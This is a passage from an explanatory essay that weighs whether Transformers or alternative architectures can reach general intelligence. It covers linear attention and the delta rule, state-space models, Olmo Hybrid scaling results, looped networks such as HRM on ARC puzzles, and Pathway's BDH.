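The move counts in ARC-AGI-3 tested this argument directly. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games they solved. Astra's results proved that expectation wrong. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, since the best models play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

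The foundation's report on these results, which Chollet reviewed before publication, describes Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization". The Next Web quotes Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Neither statement is a criticism of the Transformer. Astra's results remove one clear example of inefficient learning, though they don't show how much data Astra needed beforehand.

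### What other researchers think

The survey critics cite most often is in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the sample as 475 people, 67% of them from universities and 53% from North America. Van der Weij reports that only 19% worked for companies.

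The survey question behind the 76% figure covered current AI approaches in general, though people often cite the figure as a verdict on language models. Someone who expected AGI to come from a Transformer with a new training method could have given the same answer as someone who wanted to replace the Transformer. The report also came out in March 2025, before GPT-5 and well before the ARC-AGI-3 results, so some respondents might answer differently now. University researchers had less access to unreleased models than company researchers, but also less to gain from optimism about them. The survey is good evidence that scepticism was widespread among academics in early 2025, but weak evidence about the architecture itself.

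The Transformer's inventors disagree about how much further it can go. Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) announced a debate in San Francisco on 5 May 2026 between Kaiser and Llion Jones, another co-author of *Attention Is All You Need*. Jones, now at the Japanese company Sakana AI, was to argue for new designs alongside speakers from Pathway and Liquid AI, and applause measured by a "clapometer" would decide the winner. Pathway is developing an alternative to the Transformer and lists Kaiser among its investors and advisers, so the two sides were less opposed than the event's boxing theme suggested. The two men's statements elsewhere are more informative than the audience's verdict.

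Jones wants to replace the Transformer. According to Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), he told a conference in Munich in January 2026 that it had been a breakthrough in engineering, not in architecture. His practical reason, given in remarks published by the Japanese bank MUFG, is that generative AI would do excellent work with a million times more data about a particular client, but a bank may have only a little, and then the lack of data "becomes a barrier". He hopes better data efficiency and generalisation will remove that barrier.

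In his 2025 talk, Kaiser described largely the same problem but was less sure that the solution lay in the network's architecture. He wanted models to learn reasoning from any kind of data, do more of it in parallel and depend less on a limited context. How a model learns its chains of reasoning, including what developers reward and how they assign credit for a success, seemed to him to matter at least as much as the architecture. He also recalled that in about 2014 some researchers thought the recurrent network might be the last model anyone needed. He had since come to expect that people would have to keep finding ways to make more powerful models learnable.

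By 2026 he had left OpenAI. *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, an Unsupervised Learning interview from that year, describes him as using OpenAI's programming assistant daily and thinking it has made his research ten times as productive. It also describes him as undecided about whether Transformers can generalise the way people do.

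## Would a different architecture do better?

Many critics of today's language models object to how developers train them, but some, such as Llion Jones, want to replace the Transformer itself. One way to test their case is to train a different architecture on the same data with the same computing power. If it has the same weaknesses, the Transformer's design probably doesn't cause them. If it does better, the design explains at least part of the difference.

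It is easy to compare architectures unfairly. Two released models usually differ in their data, training and harness as well as their architecture. Even in a controlled experiment, researchers can't match everything at once, because two networks with the same number of weights may need different amounts of computation. Researchers may also tune the new design carefully and the old one hardly at all, or test only small networks, when an advantage may not last at larger sizes. If they measure only how well each model predicts text, they can miss other weaknesses, such as trouble finding a detail from much earlier in the text.

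### A memory of fixed size

In ordinary attention, the network keeps a key and a value for every earlier token and compares each new query with all the keys. A text twice as long therefore needs twice as much memory and about four times as many comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps one matrix S, called the state, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. In the simplest version, each token adds its value v and key k to the state, and a query q reads from it:

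$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{T},\qquad \text{output}_t=S_tq_t$$

State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, also update a state of fixed size at every token.

With simple addition, the network can't replace anything it has stored. A newer design, Gated DeltaNet, uses the delta rule, which first erases what the state holds under the new key. Leaving out a factor that makes old content fade, the rule is

$$S_t=S_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{T})+\beta_tv_tk_t^{T}$$

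where β controls how much of the old content to replace. In this example, β is 1 and each value is a single number, so the state is a row of two numbers.

| Step | State with simple addition | State with the delta rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store 3 under the key (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Store 7 under the key (0, 1) | (3, 7) | (3, 7) |
| Store 5 under the key (1, 0) | (8, 7) | (5, 7) |

A query of (1, 0) now returns 8 with simple addition and 5 with the delta rule. But a third key would have to overlap with at least one of the first two, so storing a value under it would change what is already stored. A larger state can hold more keys before this happens, but the number is still limited.

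In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, with either 340 million or 1.3 billion weights, to compare six kinds of linear attention. Some models had only linear layers, while others were hybrids that also had some layers of ordinary ("full") attention. They trained all models of the same size on the same amount of text.

The proportion of full attention hardly affected scores on ordinary language tests. At the larger size, the Transformer averaged 54.8%, and the best version of each linear design averaged 54.7% to 56.5%. Each linear design had five versions to choose from, while the Transformer had only one, so the small lead of some hybrids could be luck.

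Recall differed much more. On RULER, a test that includes finding details in long texts, the purely linear models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.35, compared with about 0.42 for the Transformer. Most designs came close to the Transformer or passed it once a quarter of their layers used full attention. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) cites this kind of weakness as a reason developers have been slow to use linear attention in products, since tasks such as code completion require picking out exact tokens.

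### Can a state follow the cups?

A network that updates a state at every token might seem ideal for following the five cups, which a Transformer of fixed depth probably can't do at every length. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba have the same limitation. S4 updates its state h with each input x by

$$h_i=Ah_{i-1}+Bx_i$$

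The matrix A is the same at every step, so an input can change what the network adds to the state but not how the network transforms it. The final state is then a sum of terms that involve only powers of A, which a fixed-depth circuit can compute. Mamba lets the input affect the transformation, but only by scaling each entry of the state separately, so it can't swap two entries.

In experiments on rearranging five objects, Transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers for longer sequences. A traditional recurrent network with one layer handled every length tested. In the published version of the paper, Merrill and colleagues restrict their claim to S4, Mamba and related designs, and some later designs don't have this limitation.

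The delta rule can swap two entries if its erasing term is doubled, an extension that later work credits to Grazzi and colleagues. With the key k = (1, −1)/√2 and β close to 1, the state is multiplied by one of these matrices:

$$I-kk^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-2kk^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix replaces both entries with their average, which erases the difference between the cups. The second swaps them. One update can therefore represent one swap, and a fixed number of layers can follow a sequence of swaps of any length. Chips can still do much of the work in parallel by merging these matrices in pairs, just as a Transformer can merge swaps.

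### Recurrence and attention together

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the extended delta rule in a large language model. It started from Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's openly documented Transformer with about 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers.

They first tried the idea on small networks that had to predict the results of short programs. In one task, the program swapped the values of five variables, and the network had to give the value of one of them. In another, the network had to give a single entry from a long list of 0s and 1s. A third task combined the two by swapping the variables and then using one to choose the entry.

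| Task | Transformer | Recurrent layers only | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the swaps | Falls quickly as sequences get longer | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Find one entry among 128 | Nearly perfect | 68% | Perfect |
| Do both | Gets worse as the task gets longer | Gets worse as the task gets longer | Nearly perfect |

Without the doubled term, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 36% on 128 swaps (guessing gives 20%) and to 57% on the hardest version of the combined task (guessing gives 50%). So adding recurrence to attention is not enough by itself. Three better-known hybrids, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, don't use the doubled term, so they may not have this advantage.

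The team then trained the 7-billion-weight hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. The table shows scores from later stages of training.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| MMLU Pro, a harder test of knowledge | 36.6 | 43.1 |
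| LBPP, another programming test | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| RULER at 64,000 tokens, same position method | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| RULER at 64,000 tokens, new position method for the hybrid | 70.9 | 85.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.1 points on long texts compares the two figures in the last row, so it includes the effect of a change in how the network handles word positions. When both models handle positions the same way, the gain is 6 points. The replaced layers could also look back only 4,096 tokens, so the baseline wasn't a Transformer that uses full attention everywhere.

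The later stages also differed in other ways, including batch size and data filtering, so the comparison is cleaner after the first stage. At that point, the hybrid scored higher in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but lower in programming (17.1 to 19.6). The architecture seems to help overall, though not on everything.

For a stricter test, Merrill and colleagues trained networks with about 60 million to 1 billion weights under matched conditions and fitted the results to

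$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The other letters are fitted constants, unrelated to the A, B and β above. When the researchers set both exponents to 0.22 for all designs, B was 94.9 for the Transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, a difference too large to put down to chance. If everything else were equal, the Transformer would need

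$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22}\approx1.8$$

times as much text to reach the same loss. The researchers' own projections, which let all the constants vary, range from 1.3 times at 1 billion weights to 1.9 times at 70 billion. The larger figure is an extrapolation far beyond the networks they fitted, and at one large computing budget the uncertainty in the projected loss includes no advantage at all.

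When they let the exponents vary, they found no clear difference between the architectures. The hybrid's advantage is therefore best understood as needing less data, with no clear sign that it improves at a different rate. The saving is worth a lot of money to a developer, but it is small compared with the gap between how much data language models and people need. Dividing Llama 3's training text by 1.9 would still leave more than 50,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard or read.

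The researchers hypothesize that the hybrid learns faster because ordinary text contains many small computational tasks and the hybrid can represent more of them. They leave this for others to test.

### Running the same layers again

A looped network feeds its output back through the same layers. This lets it perform more successive steps without adding weights or writing out its reasoning. The Universal Transformer, an earlier design, is a Transformer with such a loop.

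The best-known recent example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore laboratory Sapient published in June 2025. It has only 27 million weights, divided between a slow "planner" and a fast "worker" that Sapient said were inspired by the brain. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's first set of puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

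ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, still impressive for such a small network, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced the score.

| Change | Result on the public puzzles |
| --- | --- |
| Replace HRM's network with an ordinary Transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
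| Allow two loops instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight loops instead of one | About twice the score |
| Train with up to 16 loops but answer after one | More than 15 points higher than training with one |
| Train only on the examples from the test puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |

The planner and worker therefore contributed little. HRM also used more computation than the Transformer, and nobody had tuned the Transformer for the task, so even the remaining 5 points may not come from HRM's design.

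Looping mattered much more, but much of its benefit came from its effect on training. In the fourth row, both networks answer after a single loop, so extra steps when answering can't explain the difference. Training with repeated attempts produced better weights for the same architecture.

HRM is also less general than its score suggests. Its developers trained it on the example pairs from each test puzzle, though not on the answers. When it answers, it receives only a grid and an identification number for the puzzle, so it must already have learned which rule belongs to that number. It can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

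Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a single network of about 7 million weights, does better. ARC Prize, which gave it first place in its 2025 paper awards, reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. But *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting among 1,000 attempts accounted for 10.75 percentage points of the ARC-AGI-1 score, and that the model solved nothing when given a blank or random puzzle identification number.

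These networks are strong evidence that repeated refinement can make a small network much better at puzzles. They don't show that such a network needs to be something other than a Transformer. They are also specialists that depend on training for each puzzle, which makes them more like DeepMind's chess network than a general system.

### Memory that changes during use

The delta rule can also be read as a way of learning. Suppose the state S should return the value v for the key k, and its squared error is ½‖Sk − v‖². One step of gradient descent with step size β gives

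$$S-\beta(Sk-v)k^{T}=S(I-\beta kk^{T})+\beta vk^{T}$$

which is the delta rule. In this sense, as Wang and colleagues point out, the network trains a small memory while it reads.

Titans, a design from researchers at Google, replaces the matrix with a small neural network that serves as the memory. The network's weights change as the model reads, and they change more for inputs that the network predicts badly. Nested Learning, from some of the same researchers, extends the idea to several memories that change at different speeds.

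This could address the objection that a language model stops learning when its training ends, but only if the model retains what it learns. A memory that starts empty with each new text works more like a compact form of context. To demonstrate continual learning, researchers would have to show that a model keeps improving over weeks of use without losing older skills.

Pathway claims to have made progress on this with its BDH architecture. Lorica (2026) interviewed Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, in *What Comes After Transformers?*, and she called Transformers "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience". Computer Weekly's *Pathway builds truly native reasoning model to solve LLM Sudoku stumbling blocks* describes BDH as having built-in memory that supports continuous learning.

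The evidence Pathway has promoted most is BDH-CQ's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Pathway (2026) reports that the model, which has 150 million weights, solved 29.5% of them at a cost of $0.0007 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% at its low setting and cost about 11 times as much. Pathway's *introducing bdh cq* gives the difference as 57 times. The lower figure accounts for OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price on 30 July. A price cut can shrink Pathway's advantage this much without any change to either network, which is a good reason not to use prices to compare architectures.

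Pathway also says that an independent evaluation reproduced the score. That makes the score more believable, but checking only a model's answers can't show that its architecture is responsible for them. Showing that would require training a Transformer of the same size on the same data. The score also comes from public puzzles. HRM scored 9 points lower on hidden puzzles than on public ones, though the two sets may differ in difficulty.

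The full title of *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes the method as in-context learning, which suggests that the model works out the rule from examples it reads. That would make it more flexible than HRM. But each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle is independent of the others, so the score doesn't show whether BDH can learn continually. TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* reports that Pathway still plans to try the later ARC-AGI sets. It also repeats the company's claim that its designs improve with size much as Transformers do, up to 600 billion weights. That claim would be important if outsiders could confirm it.

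Jerry Tworek, the former OpenAI researcher who doubted that the Transformer would be the last architecture, has since co-founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead the early training of Google's Gemini models. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), the Chinese technology site 机器之心's account of an interview with both men, reports that Tworek once thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last piece needed for AGI, which he thought might arrive in 2025. He now thinks models must keep learning after release, and wants to build the way they learn into the architecture.

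Anil's complaint is about depth. He regards chains of thought as a patch for networks with too few successive steps, and an inefficient one because the model has to write its reasoning one token at a time. Both complaints are reasonable, but they only describe what a new architecture should do, so outsiders have nothing to compare with a Transformer. Neither founder thinks a new architecture has to discard the Transformer entirely.

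### Predicting descriptions

LeCun's proposed alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model of this kind turns the visible part of a video, x, into a vector and uses it to predict the vector for a hidden part, y. In simplified form, training reduces the error

$$\lVert P(E(x))-E'(y)\rVert$$

where E and E′ are networks that turn video into vectors and P is the predictor. E′ can leave out unpredictable details, such as how the leaves on a tree will flutter. The danger is that both networks learn to give the same vector for everything, which makes the prediction perfect and useless. Developers prevent this with safeguards such as letting E′ change only slowly.

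Despite its name, JEPA is mainly a training objective, and V-JEPA 2 is built from Transformer layers. A fair test of LeCun's idea would train two copies of the same architecture, one to predict vectors and the other to predict pixels.

### When is it still a Transformer?

Researchers don't agree on what to call a hybrid. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) calls a network that mixes full and linear attention a "hybrid Transformer", although it also proves that linear attention is a form of recurrent network. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues contrast hybrids with Transformers, even though a quarter of their model's layers use ordinary attention and most of the remaining design comes from Olmo 3.

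*On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) makes the boundary look even more arbitrary. It studies how to convert a trained Transformer into a hybrid by choosing which layers keep full attention. In a 32-layer model, a developer could keep full attention in all 32 layers, or in 31, eight or none. With all 32 the network is clearly a Transformer, and with none it is a recurrent network, but no particular number in between separates the two.

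The answer can depend entirely on what counts as a Transformer. Suppose someone builds a generally intelligent system in which eight of the 32 layers use full attention, the network loops until its answer meets a stopping criterion, and a memory keeps changing after release. People who expected Transformers to be enough could claim they were right because of the eight layers, and people who expected a new architecture could claim the same because of everything else.

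They could avoid this by predicting which components a generally intelligent system will need, such as full attention, a variable number of steps or weights that change during use. The experiments by Wang and colleagues give the Transformer's defenders some support on full attention, because the purely linear models fell well short on recall. A Transformer with a chain of thought already takes a variable number of steps, so the remaining disagreement on that component is whether taking them inside the network would use less compute or be more reliable.
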